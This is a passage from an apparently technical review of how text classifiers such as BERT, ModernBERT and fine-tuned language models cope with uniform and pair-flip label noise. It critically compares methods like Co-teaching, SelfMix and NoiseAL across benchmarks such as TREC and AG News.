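| Co-teaching+ | 84.6 | 84.0 / 83.8 | 82.4 / 84.0 | 81.2 / 77.4 | 78.8 / 72.4 | 74.2 / 46.6 | 68.4 / 29.4 |
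| JoCoR | 84.8 | 83.2 / 84.4 | 80.2 / 78.4 | 80.8 / 75.8 | 77.6 / 48.2 | 67.2 / 31.0 | 63.8 / 28.6 |
| Peer loss | 78.4 | 77.5 / 77.0 | 75.0 / 75.4 | 73.8 / 75.1 | 73.1 / 73.0 | 71.3 / 66.8 | 64.9 / 27.4 |
| Confident learning | 82.6 | 83.6 / 83.2 | 84.6 / 77.6 | 81.7 / 72.3 | 77.4 / 54.1 | 70.7 / 30.3 | 61.3 / 22.0 |
| Beta-mixture LSTM (H) | 94.2 | 92.2 / 91.9 | 89.2 / 88.8 | 85.8 / 85.6 | 83.3 / 84.5 | 82.4 / 83.0 | 81.1 / 81.5 |
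| Beta-mixture LSTM (S) | 94.4 | 92.2 / 92.1 | 90.7 / 90.2 | 87.8 / 88.3 | 84.8 / 86.3 | 83.2 / 83.4 | 82.0 / 81.5 |

**AG News**

| Method | Clean | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 78.4 | 77.0 / 77.5 | 75.6 / 76.0 | 74.9 / 69.6 | 73.0 / 65.5 | 69.3 / 47.8 | 63.5 / 15.6 |
| Co-teaching+ | 76.9 | 76.6 / 76.8 | 75.8 / 75.5 | 75.5 / 74.3 | 74.6 / 69.5 | 71.8 / 47.1 | 67.5 / 15.7 |
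| JoCoR | 77.9 | 77.0 / 77.0 | 76.2 / 75.1 | 74.5 / 70.2 | 73.0 / 62.4 | 70.1 / 38.1 | 63.0 / 15.5 |
| Peer loss | 74.0 | 73.8 / 73.4 | 72.7 / 72.2 | 72.6 / 71.6 | 71.0 / 67.1 | 70.6 / 36.1 | 65.4 / 17.5 |
| Confident learning | 80.3 | 78.6 / 77.2 | 70.0 / 69.3 | 63.2 / 61.6 | 55.2 / 54.3 | 46.9 / 46.1 | 37.4 / 36.3 |
| Beta-mixture LSTM (H) | 93.3 | 91.5 / 91.6 | 91.2 / 90.9 | 91.0 / 90.6 | 88.5 / 88.0 | 87.9 / 87.7 | 87.7 / 87.5 |
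| Beta-mixture LSTM (S) | 93.3 | 91.8 / 91.8 | 91.5 / 91.3 | 91.1 / 90.9 | 89.4 / 89.5 | 88.8 / 88.9 | 88.5 / 88.4 |

At 10% noise, the noise type makes almost no difference. At 40% on TREC, Co-teaching is 20 points worse under the pair flip than under uniform noise, and JoCoR is 29 points worse. Peer loss shows no gap on TREC until 50% noise. At exactly 50% pair-flip noise, the correct label and the wrong one are equally common, so the result depends on how ties are broken. Peer loss gets 66.8% on TREC and 36.1% on AG News at that rate.

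Confident learning performs differently on the two benchmarks. On AG News it does almost equally badly under both noise types, and from 30% noise its accuracy is three to eight points below the share of correct labels. A network that memorised its labels would show this pattern, which suggests that the pruning removed few of the wrong labels.

### Why selection by low loss breaks under a pair flip

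A low loss marks a correct label only if the network finds wrong labels less probable than correct ones. Suppose a network has learned the noisy label frequencies for clear-cut sports stories in AG News. Its losses are then:

| Noise | Loss on the correct label | Loss on a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 40% uniform | 0.51 | 2.01 |
| 40% pair flip | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 60% uniform | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| 60% pair flip | 0.92 | 0.51 |

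Under a pair flip, every wrong label on a sports story is Business, so the network can learn that pattern just as it learns the real one. At 40% noise, the gap in loss between wrong and correct labels is less than a third of the gap under uniform noise, and any uncertainty about individual texts can hide it. At 60%, the wrong labels have the lower loss. Selection then keeps mostly wrong labels, and training on them lowers their loss further. A network that memorised every label would score about 40% on AG News at this rate. The three selection methods score under 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

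Liu and colleagues also ran experiments with mixed noise, in which half of the errors follow a pair flip and half are uniform. These runs help check the explanation, because we can calculate the correct label's lead over the most common wrong label in each setting.

| Noise on AG News | Lead of the correct label (points) | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% uniform | 46.7 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
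| 30% pair flip | 40.0 | 69.6 | 74.3 |
| 40% mixed | 33.3 | 71.2 | 73.4 |
| 50% uniform | 33.3 | 69.3 | 71.8 |
| 40% pair flip | 20.0 | 65.5 | 69.5 |
| 60% uniform | 20.0 | 63.5 | 67.5 |
| 50% mixed | 16.7 | 63.9 | 67.5 |
| 50% pair flip | 0 | 47.8 | 47.1 |
| 60% mixed | 0 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| 60% pair flip | −20.0 | 15.6 | 15.7 |

Accuracy follows the correct label's lead much more closely than the noise rate. A 40% pair flip and 60% uniform noise give the same lead, and their accuracies are within two points of each other. At 60% noise, the three noise types give leads of 20, 0 and −20 points, and Co-teaching's accuracy ranges from 63.5% down to 15.6%. The pattern is similar but weaker on TREC, where 60% mixed noise leaves the correct label four points ahead and Co-teaching scores 47.0%, between its results for the two pure types.

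JoCoR's accuracy on AG News under mixed noise rises from 63.0% at 50% noise to 75.95% at 60%. The second figure is probably a misprint.

Experiments on images show the shrinking gap in losses directly. In *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?*, Shin, Ha and colleagues (2020) compared the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled CIFAR-100 photographs halfway through training, at 40% noise. Most correct labels had lower losses than the wrong ones under uniform noise, but the two distributions looked alike under asymmetric noise. They also measured how much the predicted probability of the given label had varied over the last 15 epochs, which separated the asymmetric errors from correct labels only slightly better than the loss did.

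The number of examples per class matters too. With a 45% pair flip on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, Han and colleagues raised accuracy from 49.5% to 72.6% with Co-teaching. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class, Co-teaching raised accuracy only from 32.0% to 34.8% under the same flip, but from 25.2% to 41.4% under 50% uniform noise. Yu and colleagues saw the same contrast on Tiny ImageNet, which also has 500 images per class. Co-teaching added 1.3 points under the 45% pair flip and 17.5 under 50% uniform noise. TREC has about 900 questions per class, which is closer to these datasets than to CIFAR-10. This may be why selection fails there at 40% noise, when the correct label is still the most common.

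Selection seems to limit memorisation when errors are scattered. When Liu and colleagues trained Co-teaching on TREC with 50% random-matrix noise, accuracy was 67.6% after 20 epochs and 67.8% after 100. They write that the model overfits after 50 epochs, but the accuracy they report does not decline.

### Off-topic texts

In a further condition, "white noise", the noisy texts come from unrelated fields and have random labels. Even at 60% noise, most methods lose little accuracy.

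| Method | TREC, clean | TREC, 60% white noise | AG News, clean | AG News, 60% white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 88.4 | 81.4 | 78.4 | 76.1 |
| Co-teaching+ | 84.6 | 83.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| JoCoR | 84.8 | 82.8 | 77.9 | 74.6 |
| Peer loss | 78.4 | 76.7 | 74.0 | 72.2 |
| Confident learning | 82.6 | 65.4 | 80.3 | 67.4 |
| Beta-mixture LSTM (H) | 94.2 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 93.1 |

Off-topic texts share little vocabulary with the test texts, so fitting their labels changes few test predictions. Unlike flipping, adding off-topic texts also leaves the on-topic texts with their correct labels. Confident learning is the exception, losing 17 points on TREC and 13 on AG News. This may be partly because it counts only texts with a confident prediction. If the network is unsure about an off-topic text, the method leaves it in the training set.

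Liu and colleagues conclude that a little white noise can improve a classifier, but the gains on these two benchmarks are tiny. The largest on TREC is 0.8 points, or four questions out of 500.

### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The methods use different backbones. Peer loss runs on BERT, confident learning on a three-layer feedforward network, and the beta-mixture methods on an LSTM. Accuracy on clean AG News already ranges from 74.0% to 93.3%, so differences between rows mostly reflect the networks and their training.

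Some of the results on clean labels are also strangely low. BERT with peer loss reaches 74.0% on AG News with no injected noise, whereas Zhu and colleagues' BERT reached 92.4% with 40% of the labels wrong. Co-teaching's 78.4% on clean labels is well below the score of Garg and colleagues' unprotected LSTM at 40% noise. Liu and colleagues did not include an unprotected network for each backbone, so their results can't show whether any of the methods helps.

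The ranking also reverses on the Chinese hotel reviews. With corrected labels and no injected noise, confident learning reached 95.4% and the LSTM methods about 62%. The paper's explanation is that confident learning estimates the noise pattern and copes less well with more classes. But noise can't explain this 33-point gap, because the data were clean.

At 60% pair flip, the LSTM methods reach about 81.5% accuracy on TREC and 88% on AG News. These are the most puzzling results, because no method can undo a pair flip above 50% from the data alone, and one that treats low-loss examples as correctly labeled should do especially badly. Garg and colleagues tested neither pair flips nor rates above 50%, and they used noisy validation labels.

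Even if Liu and colleagues had used clean validation labels, these would not obviously explain the result. Early stopping can only keep a good model if training produces one, and under this noise the network should learn the wrong classes from the start. The paper does not report a validation set, a stopping rule or the number of runs. It is also odd that the LSTM methods score between 81.0% and 82.0% on TREC at 60% noise under every kind of label flipping, pure or mixed, while Co-teaching ranges from 15.8% to 64.0%. The steady LSTM scores would make sense if all the LSTM runs had used similar noise whatever the condition, but nothing in the paper confirms this. The result remains unexplained, so it is not good evidence that beta-mixture weighting withstands pair flips.

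There are smaller errors as well. The printed formulas for the hard and soft LSTM methods are swapped, so the labels H and S in the tables may be too. A row of Co-teaching results attributed to the hotel reviews exactly repeats the TREC results under random-matrix noise. The benchmark is more reliable for comparing one method across noise types, since the method's backbone and training presumably stay the same. In that comparison, five of the seven methods collapse under a strong pair flip on TREC, as the theory predicts.

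### Later work on selection

Recent comparisons have found further limits to selecting examples by low loss. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, where the label errors depend on the image, Co-teaching separated correct from wrong labels well at 50% noise, but at 90% the network fitted the wrong labels so quickly that they had low losses too. The study gave its selection methods the true noise rate. DivideMix, which sorts examples by loss without knowing the rate, let more wrong labels through but partly compensated with semi-supervised learning, which uses doubtful examples without trusting their labels.

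*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) criticises keeping the same share of every batch, because the noise rate varies between batches. With 40% noise and batches of 128, the number of correct labels averages 77 but varies by chance by about five or six either way. If a batch has only 71 correct labels and the method keeps 77 examples, at least six of those kept are mislabelled, however good the ranking is. Ranking the whole training set before each epoch avoids this but requires an extra pass through the data. The paper instead proposes a single threshold for all batches, based on a measure of disagreement with the label that, unlike cross-entropy, has an upper limit. This handles uneven batches, but no threshold helps when wrong labels have lower losses than correct ones.

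*AlleNoise* is the most direct test for text since Liu and colleagues. The benchmark contains errors made by users of an online marketplace, along with clean labels checked by people. A representative selection of established methods performed poorly on these errors and did not reduce memorisation.

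## Injected noise and pre-trained language models

Liu and colleagues ran the methods in their benchmark on several different networks, mostly without an unprotected version for comparison. Zhu and colleagues avoided both problems by training the same BERT model with and without each of four methods. They ran every setting five times and reported how much the runs varied. They used AG News, with 108,000 training texts, and IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, with 21,246. They injected both uniform noise and pair flips into AG News. The two types of noise are identical on IMDB because it has only two classes.

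### Accuracy with and without early stopping

The table shows BERT's best (early-stopped) and last test accuracy, in per cent, without noise handling. It also shows the correct label's lead over the most common wrong label, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Noise | Lead | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | none | 100 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| AG News | 20% pair flip | 60 | 93.8 | 90.5 |
| AG News | 40% uniform | 46.7 | 92.4 | 84.5 |
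| AG News | 40% pair flip | 20 | 92.3 | 76.1 |
| AG News | 45% pair flip | 10 | 88.9 | 64.7 |
| AG News | 60% uniform | 20 | 89.5 | 61.6 |
| AG News | 70% uniform | 6.7 | 85.5 | 43.8 |
| IMDB | none | 100 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| IMDB | 20% | 60 | 92.1 | 86.3 |
| IMDB | 40% | 20 | 85.9 | 65.1 |
| IMDB | 45% | 10 | 80.1 | 59.0 |

At 40% noise on AG News, the best accuracies under uniform noise and pair flips, obtained with early stopping, are 0.1 points apart, which is less than the variation between runs. The last accuracies, obtained without early stopping, are 8.4 points apart. With early stopping, pair flips clearly reduce accuracy only near 50% noise, where the wrong label becomes almost as common as the correct one. Zhu and colleagues did not test uniform noise at 45%, but interpolating between their results gives a best accuracy of about 91.7% and a last accuracy of about 78.8%. By this estimate,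 pair flips at 45% lower accuracy by about three points more than uniform noise with early stopping, and about fourteen points more without it.

The voting model of Drory and colleagues predicts this pattern, because in it the noise types affect accuracy differently only between full averaging and full memorisation. With 40% noise, five neighbours and ties broken at random, the correct class wins the vote 81% of the time under uniform noise and 68% of the time under a pair flip. BERT's last accuracies of 84.5% and 76.1% look like this intermediate case.

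BERT's accuracy depends on more than the correct label's lead over the most common wrong label. That lead is 20 points under both a 40% pair flip and 60% uniform noise, but BERT does better under the pair flip, by three points in best accuracy and fourteen in last accuracy. The pair flip leaves 60% of the labels correct, compared with 40% under the uniform noise.

Pre-training explains only part of BERT's resistance to label noise on AG News, and most of it seems to come from stopping early on a large dataset. At 40% uniform noise, BERT's best accuracy is 2.0 points below its clean accuracy. Garg and colleagues' early-stopped networks, which had no such pre-training, lost 2.3 points (the CNN) and 3.2 points (the LSTM) at the same rate. By the end of training, BERT had lost more than the LSTM, although the two may have trained for different lengths of time.

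IMDB has about a fifth as many training texts as AG News, and early stopping protects BERT less there. At 40% noise, BERT's best accuracy on IMDB is eight points below its accuracy with clean labels. On AG News, the drop is two points under the pair flip that leaves the correct label with the same lead over the wrong one. The IMDB runs also vary more, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points at 40% noise and 4.1 at 45%.

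### The plateau before memorisation

The case for early stopping with BERT goes back to 2021 named-entity experiments by Tänzer and colleagues, who randomly changed up to 50% of the labels. They called the plateau between early learning and memorisation the settling phase, during which BERT ignores the wrong labels and mostly predicts the true classes of the mislabelled words.

The settling phase gets shorter as noise increases. The exact stopping point within this phase matters little, and training for a fixed number of epochs can work as well as using a validation set to decide when to stop. RoBERTa and DeBERTa went through the same phases, and RoBERTa was the most robust to noise. An image network pre-trained on photographs had no clear settling phase, so pre-training does not always produce one.

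After four epochs, Tänzer and colleagues split the training examples into two groups by loss and treated the high-loss group as mislabelled. This method identified 96% of the wrong labels at 10% noise and 97% at 50%. The precision they report implies that it wrongly flagged about 1% of the correct labels.

BERT's tendency to ignore rare patterns also makes it ignore rare classes. It needed at least 25 sentences containing a given type of entity before it began to predict that type, and its performance levelled off at around 100 sentences. If label noise removes correct examples from an already small class, BERT may therefore never learn that class, even with early stopping.

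These experiments covered only one kind of noise and used clean validation labels. Zhu and colleagues set out to test early stopping without either restriction.

### Stopping on noisy labels under a pair flip

Zhu and colleagues also compared clean and noisy validation labels under pair flips. On AG News, test accuracy differed by an average of 0.06 points at 20% noise, 0.29 at 40% and 2.00 at 45%. Part of the accuracy loss at 45% therefore comes from stopping training at the wrong time. At that noise level, BERT's best accuracy was 5.5 points below its clean accuracy, and clean validation labels would have recovered about two of those points.

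On IMDB the difference was 0.14 points at 20% noise, 1.71 at 40% and 1.76 at 45%. IMDB's smaller validation set helps explain why noisy labels do more harm there. Suppose one model is two points more accurate than another, and the weaker model's extra errors all go to the class that the flipped labels point to. At 45% noise, their measured accuracy differs by only 0.2 points. Chance shifts this difference by about 0.13 points with AG News's 12,000 validation texts and by about 0.23 with IMDB's 3,754, so the weaker model could easily score higher on IMDB.

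### What the added methods gain

The next table compares BERT with early stopping alone to BERT with early stopping and one added method. "True matrix" is forward correction with the exact matrix used to inject the errors. Jindal and colleagues designed the noise layer. Label smoothing replaces the usual training target of 100% for the labelled class with a split such as 92.5% for the labelled class and 2.5% for each of the other three.

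| Noise | No method | True matrix | Noise layer | Label smoothing | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 40% uniform | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 92.5 | 92.2 |
| AG News, 60% uniform | 89.5 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 89.9 |
| AG News, 70% uniform | 85.5 | 83.9 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 84.7 |
| AG News, 20% pair flip | 93.8 | 93.9 | 93.0 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| AG News, 40% pair flip | 92.3 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 92.4 | 90.6 |
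| AG News, 45% pair flip | 88.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| IMDB, 20% | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.3 |
| IMDB, 40% | 85.9 | 87.1 | 85.9 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| IMDB, 45% | 80.1 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 83.8 |

No method gains more than four points, and the largest gain comes from the true matrix at 45% pair flip. This fits the theory, because forward correction moves the boundary between classes from 85% back to 50% at that noise rate. Uniform noise and the equal flipping of both classes in IMDB don't move the boundary, so the matrix has no shift to correct. It gives no consistent gain in those conditions and lowers accuracy at the highest rates. An estimated matrix would probably help less, as it did in Patrini and colleagues' tests.

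The noise layer added about twelve points to the accuracy of Jindal and colleagues' CNN at 30% uniform noise, but it adds at most 0.4 points to BERT's accuracy and lowers it by two points at 40% pair flip. This supports the view that the layer's earlier gains came largely from preventing memorisation, which early stopping already does. The test may slightly understate the layer's benefit, because Zhu and colleagues describe starting it from the plain identity matrix, while Jindal and colleagues got their best results from a scaled one.

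Label smoothing is the safest choice, since it never lowers accuracy by more than a quarter of a point and requires no knowledge of the noise. Co-teaching improves accuracy on IMDB at high noise rates but lowers it in every pair-flip setting on AG News, even when given the true noise rate.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the loss distinguishes wrong labels from correct ones at early stopping. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 is chance). The table gives the AUC for BERT alone and for BERT with the true matrix.

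| Noise | No method | True matrix |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, 60% uniform | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| AG News, 70% uniform | 0.957 | 0.961 |
| AG News, 40% pair flip | 0.967 | 0.992 |
| AG News, 45% pair flip | 0.949 | 0.992 |
| IMDB, 40% | 0.913 | 0.938 |
| IMDB, 45% | 0.867 | 0.910 |

They conclude that noise-handling methods rarely make the two kinds of label easier to tell apart, but the true matrix under pair flips is a clear exception. The high AUC without any method is consistent with the collapse of small-loss selection in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, because AUC measures only the order of the losses, which a pair flip below 50% preserves for clear-cut texts. BERT at its stopping point seems to keep that order well, at least on a dataset as large as AG News.

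### Small datasets and confusable classes

AG News is an easy case for BERT because the dataset is large and its pair flips follow the class numbering instead of sending labels to the most similar class. A November 2026 study, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested harder conditions. Its classifier was built on ModernBERT-large, a newer model of BERT's type with about 395 million weights. The classifier chose among named options for a short message, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. A large language model had written the 2,818 training messages and the 1,065 test messages. The pair flip changed the correct label to the wrong option that models trained on clean labels scored highest.

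The comparison classifier uses no pre-training. It is a logistic regression on the words and character sequences in each message.

| Noise | ModernBERT-large | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| none | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| 10% uniform | 86.7 | 82.8 |
| 20% uniform | 83.5 | 79.1 |
| 40% uniform | 78.1 | 66.4 |
| 20% pair flip | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| 40% pair flip | not run | 50.8 |

At 20% noise, ModernBERT loses 7.4 points to the pair flip, more than twice the 3.4 points it loses to uniform noise. On AG News, early-stopped BERT lost only 0.6 points to a 20% pair flip. ModernBERT's smaller dataset, its fixed four epochs of training and the choice of similar classes could all contribute to the difference. No run flipped labels to a random partner, so the effect of similarity is unknown. The study also used errors on the test messages to choose the partners, which may exaggerate the damage. Each noisy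 result for ModernBERT comes from a single run.

At 20% uniform noise, ModernBERT loses half as much accuracy as the logistic regression, but under the pair flip it loses about three quarters as much. This is limited evidence that pre-training helps more against uniform noise than against class-asymmetric noise.

The study also estimated how many clean messages would give the same accuracy as the full noisy dataset. The 2,818 messages were equivalent to about 1,100 clean ones with 20% uniform noise and about 455 with the 20% pair flip. The nκ² rule from the theory of Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues gives roughly 1,400 to 1,700 for uniform noise, depending on the number of options, and about 1,000 for the pair flip. The rule correctly ranks the pair flip as more harmful but underestimates the damage from both, especially the pair flip. In a run on half the data, 20% uniform noise lowered accuracy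 by 5.6 points instead of 3.4, which is consistent with the larger losses on TREC than on AG News.

Noise also affects the probabilities that the classifier assigns. Without noise, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 20% uniform noise it was 12.3 points below, and with the pair flip 7.2 points below. Average confidence was nearly the same under the two kinds of noise, at 71% and 72%. Falling confidence can therefore be a sign of noisy labels, but it is a poor measure of how much harm they have done. Part of the fall may come from the procedure that adjusts the probabilities after training, because it also used noisy labels.

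### Larger language models

In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Li and Sen (2026) compared three text-generating models. They trained each one for three epochs on 10,000 Yelp reviews to write the word for a review's sentiment, then tested it on 1,000 more. Training changed all the weights of GPT-2, the smallest model. The two larger models were trained with QLoRA, which compresses the original weights to 4 bits and changes only small added matrices. The task has two classes, so the results can't be used to compare types of noise.

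| Model | Weights | No noise | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Typing and grammatical errors in the reviews, by contrast, changed accuracy by less than half a point at all three rates. Li and Sen suggest that typing errors may sometimes help, but the improvements on sentiment are well within what chance could produce with 1,000 test reviews.

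Llama-2, the largest model, did best at 40% label noise, but this is poor evidence that larger models resist noise better. Qwen2 has four times as many weights as GPT-2 and lost more than twice as much accuracy. Llama-2's result also depends almost entirely on the random seed. Three further runs at 40% noise reached 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The last figure is far below the 50% expected from guessing and the roughly 60% expected from memorising every label, so something else must have gone wrong in that run. The model may often have written something other than a valid label, as it did before fine-tuning, when it scored 1.1%.

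GPT-2's 75.5% is also hard to interpret, because an appendix gives that figure for flips chosen for their influence on the model and 82.3% for flips chosen at random. The appendix also compares full training of GPT-2 with training only small added matrices. Earlier work had found the second approach more resistant to label noise, but here it reached 73.9%, slightly less than full training.

Other comparisons also give little evidence that larger models resist label noise better. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, scored about 65% on two-class film reviews at 40% noise, the same as BERT without early stopping on IMDB. Neither set of experiments fine-tuned a model with more than 8 billion weights, so it is unknown whether much larger models resist noise better.

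Li and Sen also measured how similarly two models arrange the test texts internally, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. Models trained on clean labels with different seeds scored at least 0.89 against each other, while models trained on noisy labels scored between 0.11 and 0.42 against a model trained on clean labels. The changes were generally largest in the later layers, which hold most of the information about the task. Jindal and colleagues had likewise found that noise damages a CNN's representation of a text as well as its final classification.

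### A noisy dataset where filtering seemed to rescue BERT

*How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) appears to contradict the finding that noise handling adds little to BERT. Khallaf and Sharoff trained a multilingual BERT to recognise difficult sentences. They labelled every Wikipedia sentence as complex and every sentence from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, as simple. Many of these labels are wrong because Wikipedia also contains simple sentences. This noise is real rather than injected, and its rate is unknown. They measured AUC, which here is the share of pairs of one complex and one simple sentence that the model ranks correctly.

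On about 363,000 English sentences, BERT without filtering scored 0.52, which is close to guessing. A filter that groups sentences by their BERT vectors and removes outliers raised this to 0.92. On about 2.3 million French sentences, BERT scored 0.92 without filtering, and the best method reached 0.94. Khallaf and Sharoff conclude that filtering helps on smaller datasets and adds little on large ones.

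The English result probably has another cause. The filter removed only 3,037 sentences, or 0.84% of the data, and removing only the 476 that both Co-teaching and label smoothing flagged also gave 0.92. So few sentences are unlikely to reduce a working classifier to chance performance. The unfiltered run may have failed, for example by predicting "complex" for everything, which can easily happen when about 15 of every 16 sentences have that label. Retraining after removing 476 sentences at random would test this.

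The French data show a danger of filtering when classes are uneven. Co-teaching's AUC was only 0.54, and the reported shares imply that it flagged about 72% of all simple sentences as noise. Examples of a rare class tend to have high losses whether or not their labels are correct, so small-loss selection can discard most of the class.

Khallaf and Sharoff also checked by hand a sample of sentences that three methods had all flagged as noisy. They saw no reason to suspect noise in 92 of the 230 English sentences and 78 of the 237 French ones. Only 46 English and 62 French sentences had the wrong label. Many of the others were fragments, lists or leftover markup. Preliminary tests with larger multilingual models showed similar trends.

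### Flipped labels in prompts

A language model can also classify texts without further training, from a few labelled examples in its prompt. Wrong labels affect it differently than they do in training. The model's weights don't change, so it cannot memorise the errors. The labels are also words whose meanings it learned in pre-training, which gives it information that the examples alone do not contain.

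Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, gave 21 models of up to 7 billion weights four or eight labelled examples and flipped up to half of the labels. They recorded the largest flipped share at which accuracy stayed above 70%. When the Qwen2.5 models classified texts as safe or unsafe with eight examples, this share rose from 44% at 0.5 billion weights to 51% at 1.5 billion and 59% at 3 billion. With four examples, the share was slightly lower for the 7-billion model than for the 3-billion one.

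These figures are a weak measure of resistance to noise. Two of the three are above 50%, the highest share the researchers say they tested. With two classes and half the labels flipped, the examples also carry no information about which label belongs to which kind of text. A model that still scores above 70% must be relying on associations with the words "safe" and "unsafe" from its pre-training. Zhang, Zhang and Liu recognise this problem in their second task, film-review sentiment, where flipped labels had little effect on accuracy, but it applies to the first task too.

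Other studies flip every label consistently to see whether a model will follow the examples against its prior knowledge. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) swapped positive and negative in sentiment examples and moved each label to the next in a three-class task, which amounts to a 100% pair flip. It concluded that small language models cannot adopt the flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including some with just over a billion weights, predicted flipped labels better as the number of examples grew. Both results can be true, since a model may improve without switching completely.

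Fine-tuning overcomes prior knowledge more easily than prompting does. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task of deciding whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and reversed the answers "yes" and "no". Prompting alone did very badly on the reversed version, and fine-tuned models did much better. This helps when the new labelling is intentional, but it also makes fine-tuning more likely to teach a model systematic mistakes.

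## Methods that use language models to find and replace wrong labels

A language model's knowledge of what a label means can also help to correct wrong labels in a training set. Small-loss selection discards examples whose high loss suggests a wrong label. More recent methods keep the texts of these examples and relabel them using the classifier's own predictions or a larger language model.

### New labels from the classifier itself

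Qiao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *SelfMix*, use a single BERT model.

1. Train BERT on all the labels for two epochs.
2. Calculate the loss on every training text and fit a Gaussian mixture (two bell curves) to the losses. The curve with the lower mean represents correct labels.
3. Erase the label of every text that has less than a 50% chance of belonging to that curve.
4. Replace each erased label with BERT's own predicted probabilities, adjusted to give the likeliest class more weight.
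5. Train on mixtures of two texts, and repeat from step 2.

SelfMix averages BERT's summary vectors for two texts, because averaging their words would produce nonsense. For example, it might combine 80% of a sports story's vector with 20% of a business story's and train the model to predict 80% Sports and 20% Business. Two further penalties encourage confident predictions on the texts with erased labels and consistent predictions when random parts of the network are switched off.

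The table gives accuracy in per cent with a 40% pair flip. "Peak" is the highest test accuracy in any of six epochs, so it slightly overstates the accuracy that early stopping would give.

| Training data | BERT, peak / last | SelfMix, peak / last |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, 5,452 questions | 89.0 / 69.9 | 94.1 / 93.8 |
| AG News, 120,000 texts | 91.6 / 74.0 | 92.8 / 92.4 |
| AG News, 5,000 texts | 80.9 / 62.3 | 88.8 / 88.6 |

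SelfMix prevents nearly all of the late decline. It also raises peak accuracy by five to eight points on the small training sets, but by only about one point on the full AG News.

The runs on 5,000 AG News texts help explain why noise lowers accuracy more on TREC than on AG News. When the pair flip rises from 20% to 40%, BERT's peak accuracy falls by 1.8 points on the full AG News, 8.7 points on the 5,000-text sample and 6.5 points on TREC. Training set size therefore seems to account for most of the difference between the two benchmarks. It also affects the gap between noise types. With 40% uniform noise, BERT peaks at 94.1% on TREC and 92.5% on AG News. With a 40% pair flip, its peak is five points lower than that on TREC and one point lower on AG News.

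Pre-training protected unevenly against label noise. On TREC, the 40% pair flip lowered peak accuracy by 23.0 points for a CNN, 8.6 for an LSTM, 8.0 for BERT and 4.8 for RoBERTa.

When label errors depend on the text, Qiao and colleagues first rescale the losses within each class, because some classes have much higher losses than others. On AG News, with 40% of the labels wrong and the errors generated by an LSTM, BERT reached a peak accuracy of 72.7% and SelfMix reached 84.0%.

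### New labels from GPT-3.5

NoiseAL, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, gets its new labels from GPT-3.5. It trains BERT alongside a bidirectional LSTM, which memorises wrong labels sooner, and sorts the texts by how confident the two networks are in the given labels. Each network has its own moving threshold for each text:

τ(t) = λp(t) + (1 − λ)τ(t − 1),

where p(t) is the highest probability the network gives to any class in epoch t, and τ starts at 0. Suppose BERT's highest probability for a question is 60% in one epoch and 90% in the next. With λ = 0.96, the setting for BERT on TREC, the threshold is 57.6% and then 88.7%. If the given label is BERT's favourite, it passes as long as BERT's confidence is above the previous threshold.

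A Gaussian mixture on the losses then estimates whether the label is correct. The two tests together determine what happens to each text.

| Networks above the threshold | Loss suggests | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| both | a correct label | train on the given label |
| both | a wrong label | ask GPT-3.5 for a new label |
| one | a correct label | train on mixtures, as in SelfMix |

The method leaves out all other texts for that epoch. The prompt for GPT-3.5 contains the five most similar texts from the first group, with their labels. GPT-3.5 reasons step by step and answers five times, and the most common answer becomes the new label.

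NoiseAL trains on the new labels with reversed cross-entropy, a constant-sum loss that equals mean absolute error multiplied by a constant. The appendix offers a proof that this loss tolerates asymmetric noise below 50%, but the proof sets the probability of every wrong class to ε. With more than two classes, the probabilities then add up to more than 1, so the proof does not cover pair flips.

Yuan and colleagues tracked the groups on TREC with a 20% pair flip.

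| Epoch | Correct labels in the trusted group | Correct labels from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.5% | 63.8% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| 6 | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The paper attributes the rise in the last column to the networks and GPT-3.5 improving each other. But GPT-3.5 does not change, and the trusted group that supplies its examples is already as clean in epoch 3 as in epoch 6, and nearly as large. The method also computes text similarity in advance, so the choice of examples should not improve much. The questions needing new labels may have become easier, but the paper does not show this.

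The groups in epoch 6 contain 5,301 questions in total, but the paper lists only 4,952 for training and 500 for validation. Some validation questions may therefore have been in the training data.

### Separate adapters for correct and wrong labels

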